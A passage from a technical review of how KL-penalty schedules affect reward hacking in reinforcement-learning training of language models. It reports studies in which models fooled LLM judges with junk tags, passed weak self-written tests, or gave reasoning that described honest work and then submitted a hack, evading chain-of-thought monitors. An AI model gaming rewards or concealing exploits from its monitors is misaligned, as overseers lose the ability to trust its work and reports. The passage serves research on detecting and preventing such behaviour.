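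They also trained models on grade-school math problems, with answers graded by either a fixed rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but without regularization the policy still learned to fool it by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply while true accuracy fell.

| True accuracy | 0.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge |
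|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Constant KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The constant KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when a reliable rule graded the answers, but it kept the larger model from collapsing almost completely when the judge graded them. The penalty limits both useful learning and exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β or γ for these problems, so the size of the gap between the two methods is uncertain.

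Gradient regularization also helped when training on rule-graded MATH problems, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. On the hardest fifth of questions, accuracy rose from 15.4% at step 250 to 16.2% at step 1,000 with regularization, but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% without it, as training concentrated on easier questions.

The method seems to do less well on summaries. Its best result for Pythia 1B in the single-seed experiments was 58.4%. If the percentages and run lengths are comparable, that is lower than the results for the constant penalty (62.2%) and resets (78.1%). Still, a constant-strength regularizer outperformed both on most of the other tasks. Steering training away from narrow peaks may therefore matter more than the timing of pressure.

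### Strong pressure first, then less

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, changed the reward but not the KL coefficient. They trained Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) with PPO against a learned reward model, and DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With the raw reward, the proxy kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through about 33,000 training examples, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was only 0.1%.

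The paper's method, PAR, subtracts the score of a reference response from that of the new response and passes the difference x through the logistic function, giving a reward of σ(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability, based on the reward model's scores, that the new response is preferred to the reference. The reward cannot exceed 1, and it rises most steeply at x = 0, where training begins. The PAR-trained policy won 70.8% of the same comparisons.

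Fu and colleagues also tried a curve that rises slowly at first, σ(3(x − 3)). The slope of each curve shows how much an extra point from the reward model adds to the reward used to train the policy.

| Score above the reference response, x | Reward model's preference, σ(x) | Slope, PAR | Slope, slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.14 |
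| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Dividing the KL coefficient by the slope gives the coefficient that would have the same local effect with the raw reward. At the paper's setting of 0.005, PAR's effective coefficient rises from 0.02 at the start to 0.28 at x = 4, so pressure falls about fourteenfold as responses improve. Under the slow-start curve, the effective coefficient falls from about 13.5 at the start to less than 0.007 at x = 3. This resembles a schedule of rising pressure, which keeps the policy close to the reference at first and then lets it move further away.

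The slow-start curve did worse, with lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. Another measurement by Fu and colleagues may explain why. The reward model's preference tracked the judge's win rate only up to about 80%, which corresponds to x ≈ 1.4. PAR's slope has already fallen by a third at that point, while the slow-start curve is steepest at x = 3, well beyond where the scores stop being informative. A rising schedule with a frozen reward model has the same weakness if the policy reaches high scores when β is lowest.

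The analogy is limited because reward shaping varies pressure with the score, not with time. A KL schedule applies the same β to every response in a batch, whereas PAR's slope is as steep for a poor response late in training as at the beginning, and almost flat for a high-scoring response in the same batch. The slow-start curve also flattens beyond x = 3, and its maximum slope is three times PAR's. The comparison included σ(3x), which has the same maximum slope as the slow-start curve but starts fast. It would be the natural control for steepness, but Fu and colleagues report its result only as a plotted curve.

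PAR mostly makes good performance last longer. Over two passes through the data, its win rate stayed high while those of the two closest competitors declined. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it has only a limited effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint, so a developer who could identify that checkpoint would gain little. Some of the benefit also comes from stability, because PPO relies on a critic, whose predictions are easier to learn when the reward is bounded. The effect was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. Llama 3.1's win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward. With PAR, the model still hacked the reward, but its win rate ended near 62%. Qwen3-4B finished slightly better with the raw reward (84%) than with PAR (81%).

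Raising the constant KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, though it lowered the proxy reward. In this setting, weaker pressure to maximize the proxy reward improved true performance even without a schedule.

### Falling penalties with checked answers

The evidence for gradually lowering the coefficient is more favourable when a program checks the answers. In *KDRL*, the penalty pulls a 1.5-billion-parameter model towards a 7-billion-parameter teacher that is better at mathematics. The coefficient starts at 0.005 and falls by 0.00005 per step to a floor of 0.001, which it reaches after 80 of the run's 280 steps. *KDRL* compares this schedule with constants of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.005. At 0.005, responses quickly grew longer and more of them hit the length limit, while at 0.001 the model made too little use of the teacher.

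The falling coefficient averaged 57.2% across six mathematics tests, and a constant coefficient of 0.002 averaged 56.8%. The schedule's coefficient averaged about 0.0016 over the run, between two of the constants, so its average strength probably doesn't explain the lead. But the lead is very small. On the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition that each model attempted 16 times, the schedule scored 42.9% and the constant 42.1%, a difference of about four attempts out of 480. The constant did better on one of the six tests. The formula for estimating KL mattered more, since replacing the usual GRPO estimate with one whose gradient is unbiased raised the AIME score by 1.4 points.

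In the same study, a 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 32.5% with the falling coefficient, 31.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 30.8% with imitation of the teacher alone. The study did not test a constant mixture of the two on this model, so the gain could come entirely from having a teacher rather than from lowering the coefficient.

*ReToolSQL* compares a falling penalty coefficient, β, with no penalty. The researchers trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, to write database queries, with a reward based mainly on whether the query returned the right result. Accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher when β fell from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero than when it stayed at zero, a difference of about 32 correct answers out of 1,534. With a majority vote over 16 samples, the difference was 1.96 points.

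The penalty seems to have worked by keeping the outputs varied. Without it, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, mostly in the first 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model was still improving after step 100. A constant β of 0.001 might have provided the same benefit, but the researchers did not test any constant above zero. Their result therefore supports having a penalty early in training but does not show whether it should decrease later.

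Neither study looked for reward hacking. An accurate checker leaves the policy little to exploit after the penalty falls, as in Cho and colleagues' robot experiments. These results therefore don't show that a falling penalty is safe with a learned reward.

### An anchor that tightens as the reward rises

Research on image generation provides a test of the reverse arrangement. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 with automatic rewards, one for composing the requested objects and one for rendering legible text. They penalized departures from the pretrained model and multiplied the coefficient by each image's own reward, on a scale from 0 to 1:

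$$\hat\beta(x)=r(x)\,\beta_{\mathrm{init}}$$

The model is therefore almost free to change after a failed image but is kept close to the pretrained model after a highly rated one. If the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.9 during training, the average coefficient triples. As with PAR, optimization pressure falls as the score rises. This is meant to let the model learn quickly at first and then keep it from exploiting loopholes in the reward.

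The adaptive coefficient sped up training compared with a constant coefficient of β_init, with very little loss of image quality. The researchers show this through reward curves and sample images, without scores for quality. The two penalties also differed in average strength. Since the reward never exceeds 1, the adaptive coefficient is never larger than the constant one and is usually smaller. A weaker constant penalty also sped up training in their experiments but reduced quality somewhat, so a fair test would need a constant with the same average strength. They also applied the adaptive penalty to DiffusionNFT, an earlier method, and it produced fewer blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high, but that comparison varied the penalty's strength and other settings too.

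Another of their experiments is relevant to reference resets because their method uses a second, moving reference that follows the current model. When it followed quickly, the reward rose faster, but KL from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the text-reading reward but lost the rest of the scene. Moving the reference slowly avoided this. Ackermann and colleagues' better results with resets may therefore depend on long intervals between resets, or on a reward with fewer broad loopholes.

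### Which comparisons isolate the schedule

| Study | Reward in training | Comparison | Outcome measured | Schedule isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackermann and colleagues, schedule test | Learned reward model | β/i in round i, constant β, and resets | Gold reward | Yes, for one small model and one task, with no stated number of seeds |
| Ackermann and colleagues, main tests | Learned reward models | Resets and constant β | Win rate judged by the source of the preference labels | No, the reference moves while β stays constant |
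| Fu and colleagues | Learned reward model | Fast-start and slow-start reward curves | Win rate judged by another language model | No, pressure depends on the score and the curves differ in steepness |
| *KDRL* | Checked mathematical answers | Falling β and three constants | Accuracy | Yes, but the penalty pulls towards a stronger teacher |
| *ReToolSQL* | Mainly checked query results | Falling β and no penalty | Accuracy and entropy | No, there was no constant penalty above zero |
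| *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* | Automatic image scores | Coefficient scaled by reward and constant coefficient | Reward curves and sample images | No, the adaptive penalty is also weaker on average |

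## Does gradual pressure prevent an exploit from being learned, or only delay it?

Gradual pressure mostly delays exploits. If β keeps falling, it eventually passes the point where an exploit outweighs honest answers, and hacking can then spread quickly. A schedule can prevent the exploit if β stops falling before that point, or if the model first learns to earn the same reward honestly. The few experiments that compared different constant values of β fit this account. In one, a smaller β made a model hack sooner, but most of the values tested did not prevent hacking.

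### Finding the exploit

Training has to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that best-of-n sampling's chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of samples, and the same is true of a training step. If each answer has probability p of containing the exploit, a step with N samples contains it at least once with probability

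$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If an exploit appears once in 10,000 answers, the chance of sampling it at least once in a training step is about 18.5% with 2,048 samples and 56% with 8,192. The first example appears after about five steps on average with 2,048 samples per step, and after about 40 with 256.

A large β early in training does little to prevent this, because it keeps the policy near a reference that already produces the exploit at this rate. Only much rarer exploits are likely to go unsampled for a whole run. An exploit that occurs once in ten million samples would have about a 4% chance of appearing in 200 steps of 2,048 samples.

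Sampling an exploit once may not be enough for the model to learn it, because GRPO reinforces an answer only if it scores above the average for the same prompt. Suppose one of 16 answers uses an exploit that passes the tests. If the other 15 fail, its advantage is 3.9 standard deviations. If seven of them pass honestly, its advantage is 1, and if all of them pass, it is zero. An exploit therefore gets almost no reinforcement on problems the model already solves reliably. This is the strongest argument for a gentle start, but it requires honest answers to score as well as the exploit. If a learned reward overrates the exploit, the exploit keeps an advantage even when all the other answers are correct.

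Ordinary learning can also make an exploit more or less common before the exploit itself increases reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in a language-model judge and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against it. The judge gave a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The researchers dated the onset of hacking by growth in two measures: the gap between scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They also used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than bad ones.

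| Task | Feature the judge favoured | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

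Features that good answers tended to lack took much longer to spread. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the task itself reinforces a feature that accompanies good answers and works against one that doesn't. If so, slowing all learning with a large β would delay an exploit that spreads along with good answers, but it would also slow the learning that suppresses an exploit like self-praise. The evidence comes from only six runs, and the researchers did not vary β.

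### The β at which an exploit takes over

Once training has found an exploit, the tilted policy derived earlier gives the share it would reach at each β. If the exploit scores Δr more than the honest answer, its odds against that answer are the reference odds multiplied by e^(Δr/β). The two answers become equally likely at

$$\beta^{*}=\frac{\Delta r}{\ln(1/\text{initial odds})}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) derived this condition in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, while studying why training reduces the variety of a model's answers. In a small simulation, they gave a common answer a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one a reward of 1. Under the formula, the policy's preference should switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

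For an exploit with initial odds of 1 in 10,000 and a one-point lead in reward, the threshold is 1/9.21, or about 0.11. The table follows a schedule that starts at β = 0.5 and lowers β by 0.001 per step, assuming the policy reaches its optimum at every step.

| Step | β | Exploit's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.07% |
| 200 | 0.30 | 0.3% |
| 300 | 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 350 | 0.15 | 7% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 69% |
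| 450 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

The exploit's share barely changes for 300 steps, but 100 steps later the exploit dominates. The onset is abrupt even though the schedule is smooth, because the odds of the exploit depend exponentially on 1/β. Lowering β in stages has the same problem. Ackermann and colleagues' schedule divides the starting β by the round number. Starting at 0.3, this exploit's share would be 0.3% in the first round, then 7%, 69% and 98% in the next three. The change would be even sharper if no sample contained the exploit until β had reached 0.05, because the optimal policy at that point would already exploit almost always.

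The threshold depends only weakly on how rare the exploit is. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, lowers the threshold from 0.11 to 0.07. At β = 0.05, the top of developers' typical range, a one-point lead is enough for an exploit that starts at two in a billion. *KDRL* and *ReToolSQL* both started at β = 0.005. For an exploit like this one, their schedules would run entirely below the threshold, so lowering β gradually would offer no protection beyond the time training takes to find and amplify the exploit.

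Under this model, the final value of β determines whether a schedule prevents the exploit, regardless of how slowly β falls. A floor of 0.2 would hold the exploit at 1.5% indefinitely, while a schedule that ends at zero crosses the threshold of every exploit that outscores honest answers. To calculate the right floor in advance, a developer would need to know the exploit's frequency and its reward advantage over honest answers. A floor high enough to block the exploit would also block a rare useful skill with the same initial odds and reward advantage, because both have the same threshold.

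### When the exploit scores no more than an honest answer

Tests that only pass or fail a program give an exploit and a correct solution the same reward, so Δr is zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ratio of their probabilities then stays at its reference value whatever β is. Suppose the reference solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and exploits the test 0.1% of the time. The optimum has one exploit for every hundred honest solutions, even at a very small β. On a harder problem, where the reference produces an honest solution once in 100,000 answers and an exploit once in 10,000, the optimum has ten exploits for every honest solution. Exploits are therefore most likely to become common on problems the model can't yet solve.

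Because a network uses the same weights for every prompt, an exploit learned on hard problems can spread to easier ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a series of experiments under changing conditions. When prompts shared parameters, the share of hacks rose from 5% to 100% across the series, but it stayed below the base model's level when each prompt had its own parameters. In other conditions, sharing reduced hacking and a strong KL penalty did harm. Raising the penalty's coefficient β to 0.3 pulled the model back to the base model's mix of honest and exploiting solutions and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. A KL penalty helps only if the reference model's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

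### Sudden growth under constant pressure

Hacking can also spread suddenly when β never changes, because a rare behaviour gives training few examples to reinforce. *Rate or Fate?* gives an equation for GRPO that shows this. If p is the exploit's share and honest attempts earn the reward less often than exploits do, the share grows on average at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{\eta\,|J|}{\sigma(p)}\;p^2(1-p)^2$$

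where η is the learning rate, |J| is the difference between the two success rates, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. Growth is slow while p is small and fastest near one half. If σ stays roughly constant, an exploit that starts at 0.01% spends about 99% of the time before it reaches 50% at a share below 1%.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* includes a simpler idealization, in which the log-odds between two outcomes change linearly. If the odds of the exploit double every ten steps, it takes about 67 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1% of answers and about 66 more to reach 50%. This rise is less abrupt but still easy to miss, because the exploit stays below 1% of answers for half of that time.

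Wang and colleagues saw such a surge in five of their six runs with hacking, where use of the favoured feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format preference, which the model had difficulty satisfying. When they explicitly asked for each feature, the model produced the format 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A larger bonus made the model discover features sooner, but the difficulty of producing a feature seemed to determine how quickly it spread afterwards.

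An exploit's abrupt onset under a rising schedule is therefore weak evidence that β has just crossed a threshold. The exploit could have been growing slowly for hundreds of steps.

### SimHack and the other settings that move the onset

The most data on onset comes from the October 2026 study by Deng and colleagues. They carried out 325 training runs with 33 combinations of settings, using Qwen models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems. In most runs, a model could pass by writing its own weak test procedure, and in the rest by satisfying only the examples shown in the prompt. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check. They define onset as the step at which hacks reach half of the sampled answers, and they use the last step for runs that never reach that mark.

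Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argued that reward hacking depends partly on training dynamics, not only on badly specified rewards. Deng and colleagues credit it with showing that the initial frequency of hacking helps predict its onset. In their own runs, though, initial frequency was not enough to predict onset. One policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the 50% mark than another that rarely hacked at first. Repeated runs with identical settings also differed, so the researchers set out to predict a distribution of onsets instead of a single step.

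Their simulator, SimHack, does not model the network's weights. For each training problem it keeps three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step it draws answers for the scheduled problems from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities for all problems:

$$S_{t+1}\;\propto\;a(B_t)\odot S_t+b(B_t)$$

Here S_t is the table of probabilities, B_t is the batch of sampled answers, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The factor a strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, while b adds new ones. Both depend on how each answer scored relative to other answers to the same problem, and both let a hack on one problem raise the chance of hacking on another. The working version applies the update to log-odds, with some smoothing over time.

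Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict eight sets of runs of the larger one. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs at the same settings. In one of the eight cases, which used a lower learning rate, both methods had zero error, which would happen if hacking never reached 50% in those runs. Without that case, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model would take.

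Raising the number of answers per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 could make the exploit start sooner, as the discovery calculation suggests. The easy-first order discussed earlier could have the same effect.

The researchers simulated a set of problem orders to find ones that might delay hacking, then tested the four most promising in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than under four ordinary orders: random, easy problems first, most hackable first, and most hackable last. The simulated and real onset times ranked the eight orders similarly, with a correlation of 0.79. This is good evidence that changing the order of the problems can nearly double the time before hacking, even when the problems and the loophole stay the same.

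Deng and colleagues' results are not evidence about the effect of β, the KL coefficient. It was 0.001 in most runs and 0.01 in some, but they report no comparison between the two values and no schedule. Their simulator has no term for the KL penalty, so it could not predict the effect of changing β without further work. The rewards also came from tests, where a correct solution earns as much as a hack. If a learned reward scored the exploit higher, honest answers would be less able to compete.

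### Experiments that varied the penalty

More direct evidence comes from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 paper by Golechha, Black and Bloom from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They trained four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters on very hard programming problems with three known loopholes. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. With the coefficient β held constant at 0, 0.005 or 0.02, all four models learned to hack under most of these settings. In a wider test with values up to 0.1, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack faster when β was lower.

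This is the clearest sign that a KL penalty delays hacking, and it fits the threshold calculation. Passing the tests earned four points, so for an exploit with initial odds of 1 in 10,000, the threshold would be about 0.43, well above every value tested. The comparison is rough because the GRPO-style penalty in these runs differs from the one in the formula. In one run, the Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. In another, the reward collapsed before the model learned to hack again, so a hack that disappears during training may come back. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

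Results with a learned judge are similar. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a 14-billion-parameter judge, with β set to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Every policy ended with similar reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge used as the gold standard. None of these experiments lowered β during a run, but the results suggest that a schedule confined to this range would at best postpone reward hacking.

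### A penalty can hide the exploit

In June 2026, the same team at UK AISI published a follow-up that they call a preliminary investigation into a side effect of the penalty. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds, either without a penalty or with β = 0.02, with everything else the same. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer, and a language model checked whether the reasoning matched what the answer did.

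The model learned to hack with and without the penalty. Its stated reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. The model would describe an honest attempt and then submit a hack. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with one seed, did this in about 70% of cases without the penalty and nearly all cases with it.

The reasoning probably becomes unfaithful because the penalty covers it as well as the answer. The reference model reasons about solving the problem, so text about cheating incurs a penalty. The model can carry out a simple hack without that text, so it loses no reward by dropping it. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code, the rate of unfaithful reasoning fell by about half. Passing the tests earned four points, and subtracting half a point for unfaithful reasoning made the reasoning faithful, though the researchers are unsure whether training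 on this signal has harmful effects of its own. Models that hacked with faithful reasoning also behaved badly about three times as often on separate tests of misalignment.

The loopholes were few, simple and the same for every problem, which made them easy to use without reasoning. An exploit that takes several steps to work out might still show up in the model's reasoning under a penalty. The team doesn't know whether leading developers use such penalties in comparable training.

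### When a delay is worth having

A delay improves the final model if training stops before hacking begins and the model has learned more by then. Slowing all learning equally only makes the run longer. With Deng and colleagues' selected orders, hacking began almost twice as late as with the ordinary orders, but the rate of correct answers without hacking, measured before hacking began, was only 4.7% higher in relative terms.

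Stopping in time also requires a cautious estimate of onset, because identically configured runs start hacking at different steps. Half of all runs will already be hacking by the median onset, so a developer would do better to use the step by which only a fifth have started. SimHack's estimate of that step was barely more accurate than an estimate from five real runs, with losses of 0.079 and 0.083 respectively.

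A delay can also give reviewers time to find the exploit. In the schedule from β = 0.5, the exploit makes up 1.5% of answers at step 300. A reviewer who reads 200 answers at that point has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and the developer can then hold β constant and fix the reward. This is a practical reason to lower β in stages, with a check before each reduction. The check works only if the reviewer recognises the exploit and the policy has had time to settle at the current β.

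The results with Olmo suggest that such checks should examine the answers and not rely on the model's stated reasoning, and tests by Wang and colleagues support this. Two monitors that judged the model's reasoning step by step each missed three of the six cases of hacking. An agent that compared answers from early and late in training found all six and estimated when the hacking began with an average error of 20 steps. But the agent used logs that included the later stages of training, so the test does not show that it would have detected the hacking in time.

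Hacking that starts late can also make a bad reward look safe. In three of Wang and colleagues' six cases, a trial run of 200 steps would have ended before hacking began. They saw no hacking in two further settings, and suspect the model just needed more training to find the exploit.

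## Can pressure be tied to how reliable the reward model still is?

Developers can tie optimization pressure to the reward model's reliability, and several methods that do this have beaten constant pressure. The best-supported method is refitting the reward model on the policy's latest responses, but every round needs new labels. Methods that need fewer new labels track a warning sign, such as disagreement between reward models, and restrain the policy when it passes a threshold. They miss any error that doesn't produce the warning sign, and developers still need some measurements of true reward to set the threshold.

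### What a schedule fixed in advance leaves out

For the tilted policies derived earlier, a short formula gives the effect of slightly more pressure. Writing c for 1/β,

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[r_{\mathrm{true}}]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_c}\big(r_{\mathrm{true}},\,r\big)$$

where r is the proxy reward and the covariance is taken over the current policy's responses. More pressure helps as long as the responses that the policy produces now tend to have a higher true reward when they have a higher proxy reward.

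In the earlier example with three answers, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is 0.94 under the reference policy and 0.50 at β = 1. It reaches zero near β = 0.7, where true reward peaks, and is −0.61 at β = 0.5. The correlation falls only because the policy produces the overrated answer more often.

A schedule fixed in advance lowers β at the same step whether this correlation is 0.9 or −0.6. Ziegler and colleagues' controller has the same weakness, since it responds only to KL. The reward model's accuracy on its original test data doesn't help either, because the responses in that data came from an earlier policy.

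### Refitting the reward model in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers keep the reward model up to date. They repeated this loop four times, with eight random seeds for almost every setting:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold model marks the better response in each pair.
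3. The researchers train a new reward model on these comparisons, with or without the older ones.
4. They train a policy against the new reward model for 6,000 steps at β = 0.0001.

The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million. In the first round, gold reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the reference exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at high KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank every round, although most versions gained little after the third and some overoptimization remained.

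Keeping all the old comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model then learns from 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first one, so collecting comparisons from a recent policy matters too. The first round may have been easy to improve on, since 1,000 comparisons is below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

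The policy that each round started from mattered as much as the data. Restarting from the imitation-trained model was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. They attribute this to the policy's outputs, which had become too uniform for it to learn further. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights gave steady improvement on average, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

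A new reward model therefore can't be relied on to repair a policy that has already overoptimized an earlier one. A developer who wants to keep one policy through all the rounds has to stop each round before the policy overoptimizes, which favours lower pressure in the early rounds, when the reward model is weakest. Wolf and colleagues used the same β in every round, so they did not test whether pressure should rise between rounds.

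### Why a refreshed model could justify more pressure

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, the penalty weight is proportional to √(1−r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, so a more accurate proxy needs a lighter penalty. If successive refits raised r from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the weight would fall from 0.60 to 0.44 to 0.31 on the same scale. Pressure would then rise only when the developer had measured an improvement in the proxy.

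Another argument, from Wolf and colleagues, concerns stability. Ideally, the loop ends with a reward model that doesn't change when developers optimize a policy against it and refit it on the results. Known theorems guarantee convergence to such a model through repeated refitting only if small changes in the reward cause small changes in the policy, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

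A KL penalty helps meet this condition. If a refit changes no score by more than ε, the probability of any response under the tilted policy changes by a factor of at most e^(2ε/β). For ε = 0.1, this limit is 1.2 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.05. A strong penalty makes sense while each refit still changes the scores a lot, and developers can relax it as the scores settle.

The main burden is labeling. The gold model supplied 4,000 labels per run, but human annotators would also slow each round, since they would need time to read the new responses. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far also takes more computation. It means processing 10,000 comparisons over four rounds, compared with 4,000 when each model uses only the latest ones. One four-round run took about 35 hours on a single GPU, and scoring the policies with the gold model took about 18 more.

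### NOVER: refreshing the proxy without new labels

*NOVER* (2025) describes a way to keep a proxy up to date without collecting new judgements. It trains a policy to reason about questions that have a written reference answer but no automatic checker. The policy writes its reasoning, and a second model, the proxy, calculates how probable the reference answer is given that reasoning. The reasoning earns a higher reward if it makes the reference answer more probable than other attempts do.

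The proxy starts as a copy of the policy. Every 100 steps, its weights move a tenth of the way towards the policy's:

$$\text{proxy}\;\leftarrow\;0.9\times\text{proxy}+0.1\times\text{policy}$$

With a fixed proxy, the reasoning grew into long, garbled text in some runs and shrank to little more than a keyword in others. Synchronizing the proxy with the policy greatly reduced both failures, although the reasoning still occasionally grew far too long. Training became fully stable only when the researchers also rewarded short reasoning and gave no reward to badly formatted responses. The full method ran for over 200,000 steps without either failure.

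The same work shows how a fixed judge can fail. On one set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.7% before training and 36.6% after training with NOVER. Training against a lenient language-model judge lowered its score to 3.8%, because it learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. Training against a purpose-built verifier gave a score of 30.0%, but the policy learned to sketch the first steps of a calculation and get credit for the solution the verifier then worked out.

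NOVER's success depends on its fixed reference answers, which stop the proxy and the policy from drifting together towards a shared mistake. A reward model for open-ended quality has no fixed reference answers, so copying the policy's weights into it would add no information about what people want. The evidence for synchronization comes from response lengths during training, so it mainly concerns stability.

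### Constrained training: stop at a target score

Other methods leave the reward model alone and adjust the pressure. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, first find the proxy score at which true performance peaks, which they call the proxy point. They then train the policy to reach that score while staying as close to the reference as possible. Their most successful version solves

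$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi}\;\;-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sum_i \xi_i\,\big(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big)$$

Here v_i is the policy's average score on reward i, θ_i is the target for that reward, and ξ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts as it goes:

$$\xi_i\;\leftarrow\;\xi_i+\eta\,\big(\theta_i-v_i(\pi)\big)$$

where η is a step size. With a single reward, a positive ξ has the same effect as a KL coefficient of 1/ξ. While the score is below the target, ξ grows and pressure rises. Once the score passes the target, ξ falls, and if it becomes negative, training pushes the score back down. The method therefore begins like a rising schedule but can reverse itself.

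Among all policies with a given average proxy score, the one closest to the reference is a tilted policy. In the ideal case, the method therefore finds the β at which the tilted policy reaches the target score. The developer has to know the right target score but doesn't need to know β.

Moskovitz and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured the reply's word overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent. They used an average of other automatic measures as a proxy for true reward. Constrained training reached a higher final score than PPO with fixed reward weights when both methods had the same number of preliminary tuning runs. The difference in stability grew when they trained for three times as long, because the fixed weights suited only the original length.

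Setting the targets 10% too low gave faster early progress but a lower plateau, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Targets found by studying each reward separately did worse than targets found jointly, because the two rewards are correlated and optimizing one affects the other.

Finding the targets took several complete runs, so the researchers also tried searching for them within a single run, periodically measuring true performance and adjusting the targets to improve it. This worked well with much less computation, but they warn that the search may have started near good targets because the range of possible targets was small.

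*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* applied the method to a single learned reward model and found that ξ stayed high for too long after the policy had reached the target. The original version passes ξ through a smooth function that keeps it between −1 and 1, which made it respond slowly. This delay is harmful with a learned reward because the policy is still under strong pressure just as the score stops being informative. The researchers clipped ξ to the same range instead.

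### GARDO: penalize only the suspicious answers

Instead of restraining every response, He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a method for training image generators, apply the KL penalty only where the reward looks wrong. For each image x, they calculate

$$U(x)=w_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x)-\text{average of } w_{\mathrm{aux}}(x)$$

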